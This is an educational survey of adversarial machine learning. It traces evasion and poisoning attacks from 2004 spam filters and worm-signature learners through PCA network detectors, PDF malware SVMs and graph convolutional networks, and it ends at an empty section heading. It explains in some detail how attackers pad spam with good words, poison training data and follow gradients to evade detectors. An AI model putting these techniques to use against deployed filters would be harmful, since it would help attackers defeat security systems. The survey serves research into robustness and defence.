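# Adversarial examples, evasion and poisoning: from spam filters to graph neural networks

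## Terms needed: classifiers, attackers and graph models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The system under attack is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it may sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, photographs by the object they show, or bank customers into honest and fraudulent. An attacker who gains from a wrong answer can alter the input (evasion) or the data from which the program learns (poisoning). According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers demonstrated evasion of spam filters in 2004, and the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that detected computer worms. Later work on image recognition made the subject famous by showing that changes too small for a person to notice could cause a wrong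 answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) extended this work to graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network partly by their links. In all these areas, researchers have often tested defences against weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them.

### Classifiers, loss and margin

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x and returns one number for each class. A grey photograph becomes a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and an email can become a list of ones and zeros that mark which words occur in it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a neural network that first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each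 logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

The function also depends on parameters θ, the weights inside the network, which are set during training. Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For classification this is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training searches for the θ with the lowest average loss over the training examples. It uses the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. Each step moves the parameters a little against the gradient, and training may take thousands of steps.

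Nothing restricts this calculation to parameters. One can equally hold θ still and ask how the loss changes when each number in the input changes, and that gradient is the basic tool of the attacker. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, put the two problems next to each other. In slightly simplified notation they are:

- training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ
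- attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, for δ in Δ

Here y is the correct class, δ is the change to the input and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues conclude that successful attacks should not be very surprising. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on ordinary data, and its objective has no term for inputs chosen to cause errors.

The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. The loss does not show this directly. With seven classes, for example, a loss of 1 means that the correct class has a probability of 0.37, which may or may not be the highest. Logits and log-probabilities give the same margin, because log-probabilities are the logits with the same amount subtracted from each. Some papers reverse the sign. Zügner and colleagues,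 for example, subtract the true class's score from the highest other score, which gives the attacker a quantity to maximise.

A toy classifier with two classes and three input numbers illustrates this. It scores the true class as 2x₁ + 0.5x₃ and the other class as x₂ + 1. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.7), the scores are 1.35 and 1.20, so the margin is 0.15 and the prediction is narrowly correct. The gradient of the margin with respect to the input is (2, −1, 0.5). To push the margin below zero, an attacker would therefore lower the first and third numbers and raise the second. Changing the first number has the largest effect per unit of change.

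### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion and poisoning differ in when the attacker acts. In evasion, the attacker changes an input to a model that has already been trained and whose parameters are fixed. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data before the model is trained, so training produces a faulty model.

Phishing pages offer an everyday example of evasion. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector that inspects images of web pages for signs of fraud. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to mislead it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images, without computing any gradients.

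An everyday example of poisoning is an attack on a spam filter that learns from incoming mail. The attacker sends spam padded with many words that are common in legitimate messages. Once the filter has trained on that spam, it treats those words as signs of spam and starts to discard legitimate messages.

Poisoning is usually harder to compute than evasion. An evasion attacker searches over δ with θ fixed, but every change to the data that a poisoning attacker considers leads to a different θ, so the search for the best change includes training the model as an inner problem. Attackers also differ in their goals and in how much they know about the model, distinctions that work on spam filters introduced to the field.

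### Measuring a change

An attacker with no limits could replace a spam message with a real letter from a friend, and the filter would be right to let it through. An attack is only interesting if the change is small in some stated sense. Most work on images uses one of three distances between the original input and the altered one, which Carlini and Wagner define as follows:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number. A limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel, but each only slightly.
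- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ0 is the count of numbers that changed, however large each change is.

Two attacks on the toy input (0.5, 0.2, 0.7) show how far these can disagree.

| Altered input | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.17 | 3 | −0.20 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 | −0.45 |

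Both attacks cause an error, but a budget of 0.1 in ℓ∞ permits only the attack in the first row, and a budget of one changed number permits only the attack in the second. A claim that a model is robust is therefore meaningful only with a stated distance and budget.

For a linear model like this one, we can calculate exactly how large a change an attack needs to succeed. Mądry and colleagues show that the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget ε shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The absolute weights in the toy case are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the margin can fall by at most 3.5ε, and no attack with ε below about 0.043 can succeed. The same rule explains why models whose inputs contain many numbers are sensitive to small changes. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1, changing each number by 0.01 can move the output by one point.

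None of these distances matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Rotating a photograph slightly barely alters how it looks to a person but changes most of its pixels, so the rotated image can lie far outside a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget.

### Graphs and the graph convolutional network

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join them in pairs. In a credit-scoring system, the nodes might be customers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections to several high-credit customers to evade a detector. Research papers more often use citation networks, especially Cora, which *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) likens to MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used as a first test for image classifiers. Cora contains 2,708 scientific papers in seven subfields of AI,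 with 5,429 citation links between them.

Two tables of numbers describe such a graph. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column for each paper, with a 1 where two papers are linked and a 0 elsewhere. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) ignores the direction of citations, so the matrix is symmetric. The feature matrix X has one row for each paper and one column for each word in a fixed vocabulary, which contains 1,433 words in Cora.

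The average paper in this graph has about four links, so one false citation is a large addition to its neighbourhood. Only 0.15% of the almost 3.7 million possible pairs of papers are linked, so an attacker who may add edges has far more options than one who may only delete them. Each entry of A is either 0 or 1 and can't be changed slightly, so attacks on graphs usually have an ℓ0 budget, which limits the number of edges and features that the attacker may flip. An undirected edge occupies two entries of the matrix, but Zügner and colleagues count it as one change.

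Node classification is the task of predicting the class of every node when only a few classes are known. In the standard Cora experiment the model receives 20 labels for each subfield, 140 in total, or about 5% of the papers. The model that most attacks in the early graph literature take as their target is the two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling:

Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂)

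The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The model uses the first set of weights (W₁) to combine each paper's word features (X) into a shorter list of numbers. It then mixes each paper's list with those of its neighbours (Â) and replaces every negative number with zero (σ). Next, it uses the second set of weights (W₂) to combine the resulting numbers into one score for each subfield, and mixes each paper's scores with its neighbours' again (Â). Softmax turns each paper's scores into probabilities. The result, Z, has a row for each paper and a column for each subfield.

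Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. First, every node gets a link to itself, so that its own features stay in the mixture. Then the entry for each linked pair u and v becomes 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where d is a node's number of links, including the one to itself. For example, a paper with three citation links has d = 4, and its own features have weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has d = 2 and weight about 0.35, while a neighbour with 15 links has d = 16 and weight 0.125. Neighbours with fewer links therefore get more weight. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) point out in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* that, apart from this weighting, the operation is close to a plain average over a node and its neighbours.

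As with other classifiers, gradient descent adjusts W₁ and W₂ to reduce the loss, which here is the cross-entropy summed over the labelled nodes. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 56% for a two-layer network that ignores neighbours and 80% for a two-layer GCN. The links help because linked papers tend to belong to the same subfield, so a false link between subfields gives the model misleading evidence. The formula mixes neighbours twice, which makes each prediction depend on everything within two steps of the node. An attacker can therefore change how the model classifies a paper without altering that paper, which has no counterpart when a classifier handles each photograph or email separately.

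### Transductive and inductive learning

In the Cora experiment, the model trains on 140 labels, but X and A contain the words and links of all 2,708 papers, including the test papers. This is called transductive learning. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016), the source of Kipf and Welling's experimental set-up, defines it as learning that aims only to label the unlabelled examples present during training. Inductive learning aims to produce a classifier that also works on examples that were not present during training.

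Hamilton and colleagues ran the inductive version on a much larger citation network, with 302,424 papers from six biology-related fields. They trained on papers from 2000 to 2004 and tested on papers from 2005, which joined the graph only after training. Using neighbours still improved the results. A classifier that used only each paper's own features reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.575, while an inductive variant of the GCN reached 0.772.

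The GCN formula fits both settings because the sizes of W₁ and W₂ depend on the number of words and classes, not on the number of papers. The settings differ in which graph is present during training. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) states that in the inductive setting, the training graph holds the training nodes and the edges among them, and the remaining nodes and edges appear only at test time. In the transductive setting, the training and test graphs are identical, so tampering with the test papers before training also tampers with the training data.

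The choice of setting can decide whether a defence looks good. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes a trivial defence against evasion in the transductive setting. The defender stores the clean graph from training and, whenever an altered graph arrives, classifies the stored copy instead. No attack then has any effect on accuracy, but the model is no better at coping with a false citation. The defence also does not work for next year's papers, which the stored copy does not contain. Many studies of robustness on graphs nevertheless adopted this setting along with Cora and similar datasets, which were built for transductive learning. Some recent work avoids relying on it. *AuditVotes* (2025), which develops a provable defence, keeps all validation and test nodes out of the training graph. *EvA* (2025), which develops an attack, reports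 transductive results only as a supplement because the setting gives a false sense of robustness.

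## Spam filters and the first threat models, 2004 to 2010

In 2004 the standard statistical spam filter was naive Bayes, a classifier that counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the evidence as if words occurred independently. Spammers had learned to defeat it by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Researchers had no agreed way to describe such an attacker or to measure how well a filter would resist one. Over the next few years they developed both, first for evasion and then for poisoning.

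### How good words defeat a linear filter

Naive Bayes is a linear classifier: it gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. In the simplest version, the weight is the natural logarithm of the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, so a weight of +2.0 belongs to a word about seven times as common in spam. An offset accounts for how much spam arrives overall and how reluctant the filter should be to block a message. A filter with only four words might look like this:

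| free | winner | meeting | report | offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −1.5 |

The filter blocks any message that scores above zero. A spam message containing "free" and "winner" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2.0. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "report", the score falls to −0.1 and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. Deleting "free" would lower the score by 2.0 in a single change, but a spammer offering something free may want to keep the word.

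The attack needs few added words because two words carry all the evidence of legitimacy. If the same total weight, −2.1, were divided equally among 21 words, at −0.1 each, the spammer would have to add 20 words to bring the score down to zero. More generally, when every word is equally easy to add, the spammer starts with the most negative weights, so the number of words needed depends on how much the k largest weights, in magnitude, add up to. If n words share a total weight of magnitude S, the k largest add up to at least kS/n, which is their sum when all the weights are equal. The spammer therefore has to add the most words when the weights are equal.

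### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter spam but not legitimate mail. Each alteration has a cost, and each spam message that gets through has a value, so the adversary disguises a message only when the lowest-cost successful disguise costs less than the message is worth. Finding that disguise is a form of the knapsack problem, because each change lowers the message's spam score by some amount and the adversary must choose the lowest-cost set that brings the score below the filter's threshold. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast exact method is known for all cases, but the adversary can find a good approximation quickly by rounding the scores. When every added word has the same cost, the adversary starts with the words that lower the score most.

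Game theorists would usually look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues judged this impractical because the number of possible classifiers is enormous and real spammers don't play perfectly. Instead, they had the players take turns. The filter trains on unaltered mail, a simulated spammer computes the best disguise against it, and the filter then adjusts to that spammer.

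The adjustment changes one probability in naive Bayes, the probability of seeing a particular message x′ given that it is spam:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original message x that the spammer would turn into x′

The new filter is more suspicious of a message that is padded with good words and falls just below the old threshold, since many spam messages would look like that once disguised. It lets through a message that the old filter would have blocked but that a spammer could easily have disguised, because a rational spammer would not have sent it in that form.

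Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when a blocked legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as a missed spam message.

| What the spammer may do | Naive Bayes | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
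| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adjusted filter almost completely undid the first two attacks, and it blocked at most one legitimate message in each of the three attacks. But the test favoured the filter. The simulated spammer attacked the original filter without knowing it had changed, whereas an adaptive attacker would have targeted the adjusted one. The defender also knew the spammer's costs and strategy exactly.

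A repeated version of the game came closer to that. In each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model, which later work would call a surrogate. The adjusted filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. Once the spammer had used a set of good words, they became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them until they looked legitimate again.

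### Finding a cheap evasion without knowing the weights

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights, so *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives the attacker only one blocked message, one accepted message and the ability to send test messages to an account behind the filter. The attacker sees only whether each test message gets through, which makes this a black-box attack. The attack succeeds if it finds a message that passes the filter and stays close to the original sales pitch, even if the attacker never fully reconstructs the filter.

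Lowd and Meek showed how to estimate every weight of a linear classifier with continuous inputs by changing one feature at a time until the decision flips. The evasion with the lowest penalty for the attacker then changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its penalty. Word features are harder to attack because a word is either present or absent. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, but an attacker can find a nearly optimal evasion without knowing this for every word.

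The method starts from the accepted message and lists the changes that separate it from the spam the attacker wants to send. It undoes these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes. It also tries to replace two remaining changes with one new one, and it stops when neither step helps. Lowd and Meek proved that the result has at most twice as many changes as the smallest possible evasion. If an evasion with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in the final message combined, so the method would have found a replacement and continued.

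They tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression. Both add up word weights, but maximum entropy chooses them to predict the labels directly. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median evasion took 23 changes and about 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and about 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. Limiting the search to 1,000 common words cut the median queries to 25,000 and 10,000, but raised the median changes to 34 and 12. These medians leave out 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, in which the search failed at its first step.

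Hundreds of thousands of queries is a lot for one message. A spammer can use the same queries for many messages by finding a list of good words and adding it to each one. Lowd and Meek studied this attack in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). The table shows how many words were needed to get half of the previously blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets.

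| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary text but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer. So many spam messages already contained them that they had become signs of spam.

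The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam before any attack, but nine well-chosen words could defeat it. The reason is the same as in the four-word example. Lowd and Meek rescaled both filters' weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On that scale, the average negative weight was nearly the same in the two filters (−0.023 and −0.024), but the most negative weight was −0.63 for maximum entropy and only −0.13 for naive Bayes. When they retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the good-word attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. It was still easier to evade than naive Bayes, and they expected that increasing the penalty further would reduce its accuracy on ordinary mail.

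Retraining worked much better in Lowd and Meek's tests. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam caught by naive Bayes by 63% to 87%, and by maximum entropy by more than 99%. After training on 5,000 more messages in which the spam contained good words, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The tests did not include a spammer who then probed the retrained filter for new words. Lowd and Meek said they hoped filters could retrain faster than spammers could search. They were more pessimistic about giving random answers to confuse the spammer's tests, since a spammer can average out the noise by repeating a test.

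One of their open questions was whether the same approach would work for relational problems such as collective classification, where the prediction for one item depends on the items linked to it. The 2018 attacks on graph neural networks involve this kind of problem.

### Retraining gives the attacker a way in

Because spam filters are retrained frequently, spammers write part of the training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a test in which a poisoned filter became biased towards spam and blocked more legitimate mail. The researchers who ran the test proposed giving less weight to common words, which an attacker can easily guess.

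The same problem arises for systems that learn to recognise computer worms. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), attacked Polygraph, which learns a signature for blocking a worm from captured copies of it. One version of Polygraph puts into the signature every string of bytes that appears in all the copies, and blocks only traffic that contains the whole set. The attacker can therefore include 400 meaningless strings, each of which appears in a given copy with probability p. After the system has seen s copies, about 400·pˢ of these strings will have appeared in all of them by chance. A new copy must contain every one of them to be blocked, so the signature misses the following share of copies:

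1 − p^(400·pˢ)

With p = 0.995 and 100 captured copies, about 242 meaningless strings remain in the signature, so it misses 70% of new copies. In a more effective variant, the worm includes all 400 strings at first and drops one each time a new signature appears. Newsome and colleagues simulated an outbreak of this worm among a million vulnerable machines. Without the attack, the worm infected 4,990 of them before the system had the five copies it needed for a correct signature. With the attack, it infected 330,000, even though every new signature reached all machines instantly in the simulation.

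All of the poisoned samples were real copies of the worm with correct labels, so closer label checks would not have helped. A system called Hamsa, which stops adding strings once the signature causes few enough false alarms, missed 5% of copies, compared with 70% for Polygraph. Polygraph's naive Bayes version resisted both forms of the attack, but Newsome and colleagues defeated it with a different attack. They chose strings that also occur together in a small share of innocent traffic and put only some of them in each worm. Innocent messages with the full set then looked more suspicious than the worm, so any threshold that caught the worm would also block those messages. Newsome and colleagues recommended running the vulnerable software to see which bytes caused the infection.

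*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes poisoning attacks on SpamBayes, a widely used open-source filter. The attacker sends spam padded with words that appear in legitimate mail. When the filter trains on these messages, correctly labelled as spam, it learns to block legitimate mail containing the same words. The attacker's aim is either to make the victim stop using the filter or to block one particular message.

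SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Before some smoothing, the score is

f_spam / (f_spam + f_legit)

where f_spam is the fraction of the spam in the training data that contains the word, and f_legit is the same fraction for legitimate mail. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which suggests legitimate mail. If 101 attack emails containing the word join the spam, its score rises to 0.83. A word that occurs in 50 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones would move only from 0.05 to 0.13. The attack works mainly on rarer words, and a single email can contain tens of thousands of them.

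In the dictionary attack, each email contained a very long list of words. With 10,000 training messages and attack emails making up 1% of the total, a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussions caused SpamBayes to misfile 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the 1% figure understates how visible the attack is. At 2% of messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined.

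The focused attack needs far fewer words but more knowledge of the target message. For example, a contractor could try to make a client's filter block a rival's bid by sending the client spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 chosen messages. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a message changed its classification in 60% of cases.

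They tested two defences. One, called Reject On Negative Impact, trains small filters with and without each new email and discards the email if it does too much harm. It caught every dictionary attack email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the focused attack, because that attack harms the filtering of a message that has not yet arrived. The other defence moved the thresholds for spam and legitimate mail to fit the poisoned scores. This stopped legitimate mail from being classed as spam, but almost all actual spam became "unsure", even when attack emails were only 1% of the training data.

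Poisoning can also be gradual. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that looks for unusual traffic in a large computer network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. The detector treats traffic along the four main directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much lies outside them. An attacker who plans to flood one route spends the week before the flood sending varying amounts of useless traffic along it. The extra variation shifts the main directions towards that route, which hides the later flood.

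On data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes, the unpoisoned detector missed 4% of floods. When the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 24%. In the slower Boiling Frog attack, the attacker increased traffic by 5% from week to week and had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) develops this trade-off between time and added traffic. Making the detector treat more directions as normal did not protect it.

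### From three axes to a threat model

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave researchers a shared way to classify these attacks along three axes. The first is influence, which separates causative attacks, now usually called poisoning, from exploratory attacks, of which evasion is the main kind. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity violation lets something malicious through, and an availability violation makes the system block so much legitimate activity that it becomes hard to use. The third is specificity, which separates targeted attacks on particular inputs from indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of them.

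| Attack | Influence | Harm | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good words added to spam | Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Focused attack on SpamBayes | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
| Useless traffic before a flood | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |

The axes don't cover how much the attacker knows or how much the attacker can change, both of which determined the results above. Huang, Joseph and colleagues added a discussion of what limits an attacker's capabilities in particular applications in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011).

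Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), organized the threat model around the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal covers the kind of harm and how specific it is. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its parameters. Capability includes influence over training or test data and limits on what the attacker may alter. They also recommended measuring performance as the attack grows stronger, since a result at only one strength can mislead. In the four-word example, the goal is to get a spam message through, the attacker knows all the weights, and the capability is the number of words the attacker can add. Adding one word can lower the score only to 0.7, so the filter still catches the message, but adding two can get it through.

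NIST's 2025 taxonomy (AI 100-2) keeps this structure. It classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It adds privacy to integrity and availability as possible targets, and it describes knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. It also distinguishes between poisoning that degrades a model generally, poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs, and backdoors.

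The word "targeted" has changed meaning. Barreno and colleagues call an attack targeted if it is aimed at particular inputs, such as one rival's bid. In work on images, including that of Carlini and Wagner, it usually means that the attacker has chosen the wrong answer, for example that a photograph of a dog should be classified as a truck. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. This distinction hardly arises for a spam filter, which has only one possible wrong answer for each message. With more classes, an attack meant to cause any error on one chosen photograph is targeted in the older sense and untargeted in the newer one. Many graph papers use "targeted" in the older sense, for an attack on one chosen node whatever class it ends up in, though "local attack" is a clearer name.

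## Gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers, 2012 to 2014

A linear spam filter gives each word the same weight in every message, so a spammer can use one list of good words for all of them. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of adding a word depends on what else the message contains. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall an idea spreading around 2010 that nonlinear classifiers might therefore be harder to evade.

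### A PDF detector that seemed hard to fool

Both the best-known evidence for this idea and the first evidence against it involved the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes, here malicious (+1) and legitimate (−1), with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. It allows some examples inside the gap or on the wrong side, and a parameter C sets the penalty for them. In work on SVMs, this gap is called the margin, but it is a property of the whole classifier and differs from the margin of a single prediction.

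A nonlinear SVM scores an input x by comparing it with the training examples xᵢ:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is the class of example i, and αᵢ is a weight learned in training, which is zero for many examples. The kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The SVM classifies an input as legitimate when g(x) is below zero.

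In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) trained SVMs to detect malicious PDF files from how their objects are nested. They assumed an attacker who knew the model completely but could only add content, since removing parts of a malicious file might stop it from working. A linear SVM was easy to evade by adding whatever content had the most negative weight, but this failed against an SVM with an RBF kernel. They then tried the most aggressive attack they could think of, which was to take the legitimate file that the SVM classified most confidently and copy all its features into each of 5,000 malicious files.

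The RBF SVM missed 28 of the malicious files before the attack and 30 afterwards. The paper gives the success rate as 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack cut the linear SVM's detection rate to about 50%. Šrndić and Laskov had no mathematical explanation for the difference. They suspected that an attacker could not easily invert the kernel's nonlinear transformation, and suggested that models that are hard to interpret may also be hard to evade.

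The attacker in this test knew everything about the model but used that knowledge only to choose which file to copy. Copying works well against a linear SVM because each added feature contributes its weight regardless of what else the file contains. An RBF SVM compares whole files, and a padded malicious file keeps all its malicious features, so it may not closely resemble any legitimate file.

### Descending the classifier's score

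Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, designed an attack for nonlinear models. Šrndić and Laskov were both members of the team. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves this problem:

minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The function d is a distance suited to the application, and d_max is the budget. The attacker keeps lowering the score after it falls below zero, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch inputs that only just cross the boundary.

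The gradient of g shows which changes lower the score fastest. For a linear classifier, it is the list of weights and is the same everywhere. For an RBF SVM, it depends on the current input:

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

A step against this gradient moves the input towards nearby legitimate examples and away from nearby malicious ones. The attacker computes the gradient at the current point, takes a small step, and repeats, without having to invert the kernel's transformation. If a step exceeds the budget, the attacker moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. When features can change only in whole units, the attacker picks the permitted change that best matches the gradient step.

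This method can stall where the score is nearly flat. Suppose inputs are single numbers, the only legitimate example is at 0, and the score is g(x) = 0.5 − exp(−x²). An input evades detection if it is within about 0.83 of zero. At x = 1 the slope is 0.74, so the attacker can easily lower the score. At x = 3 the slope is only 0.0007, and the search may stop because a step barely changes the score.

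Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards similarity to legitimate data:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum covers n legitimate examples. The parameter h sets how far their pull reaches, and λ sets how strong it is. In the one-number case, with λ = 1 and h = 10, the new term has a slope of 0.074 at x = 3, about 100 times as steep as the classifier's score. It leads the attacker towards the legitimate example until the classifier's gradient becomes useful. It also helps in regions with little training data, where the score may be unreliable. But the attacker takes a less direct route and may need more changes.

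An attacker who can't see the model can use a surrogate. Biggio and colleagues assumed that this attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but had neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collects similar examples, labels them with the target classifier, trains a surrogate on them and runs the gradient attack against it. The attack succeeds if the target also misclassifies the altered input.

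### Results on PDF files and digits

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, using half of them for training in each of five random splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could raise these counts but not lower them, so the budget was the number of added keywords. Adding keywords to a real file is easy because the PDF format allows a new version of a document to be appended to the old one. The table compares the results for an attacker who knew the model, with each classifier's threshold set to give false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files.

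| Classifier | Gradient of the score only | With the pull towards legitimate files |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Almost always evaded with 5 to 10 added keywords | Evaded less often with the same budget |
| RBF SVM | Evaded, but less easily than the linear SVM | Evaded significantly more often at γ = 1 |
| Neural network | Search stalled for most malicious files | Evaded much more often |

Attacks that used only the gradient worked almost as well with a surrogate trained on 100 examples as with full knowledge of the model. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes these results as the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable to evasion.

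The experiment showed that a nonlinear model gives no general protection, although the RBF SVM was harder to evade than the linear one. It did not directly retest the earlier detector, which used different features and far more data. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

The team also changed an image of a handwritten 3 until an SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the total change to the equivalent of turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The altered image looked like a mixture of the two digits when the attack included the pull towards real 7s. Without that pull, it looked only slightly like a 7, but the SVM still classified it as one. Biggio and Roli later presented the digit experiment as an attack on nonlinear models, but the 2013 paper specifies a linear kernel.

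Biggio and colleagues proposed a defence that draws the boundary more tightly around legitimate examples, so that unfamiliar inputs no longer count as legitimate, though they expected this to cause more false alarms. Biggio and Roli describe a later test of a similar defence, in which a robot's vision system rejected inputs far from its training data. The defence helped only against small changes. With larger ones, the attacker could make the system's internal representation of an image indistinguishable from that of another object, even though the image still looked nothing like that object.

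### Measuring robustness at more than one budget

The PDF results were reported as security evaluation curves, which plot a classifier's performance against the attacker's budget. The curve gives the ordinary error rate at a budget of zero, then shows whether performance falls gradually or collapses after a few changes. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, for example, would perform better than naive Bayes at a budget of zero, but worse once the attacker could add enough well-chosen words.

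Biggio and Roli argue that the attacker should use the whole budget on each input to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. A common alternative is to find the smallest change that causes an error on each input and report the average. This average measures how sensitive a model is, but not how many inputs an attacker with a given budget could make it misclassify.

A curve also depends on the attack used to draw it. The same neural network's curve looked reassuring when the attack followed only the gradient, and much worse when the attack included the pull towards legitimate files. When one attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, which is why the copying attack was such weak evidence about the RBF SVM. Biggio and Roli conclude that resistance to an attack designed for another type of model provides no meaningful information about a worst-case attack. A fair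 comparison gives the attacker the same knowledge and budget against each model, and adapts the attack to each one.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

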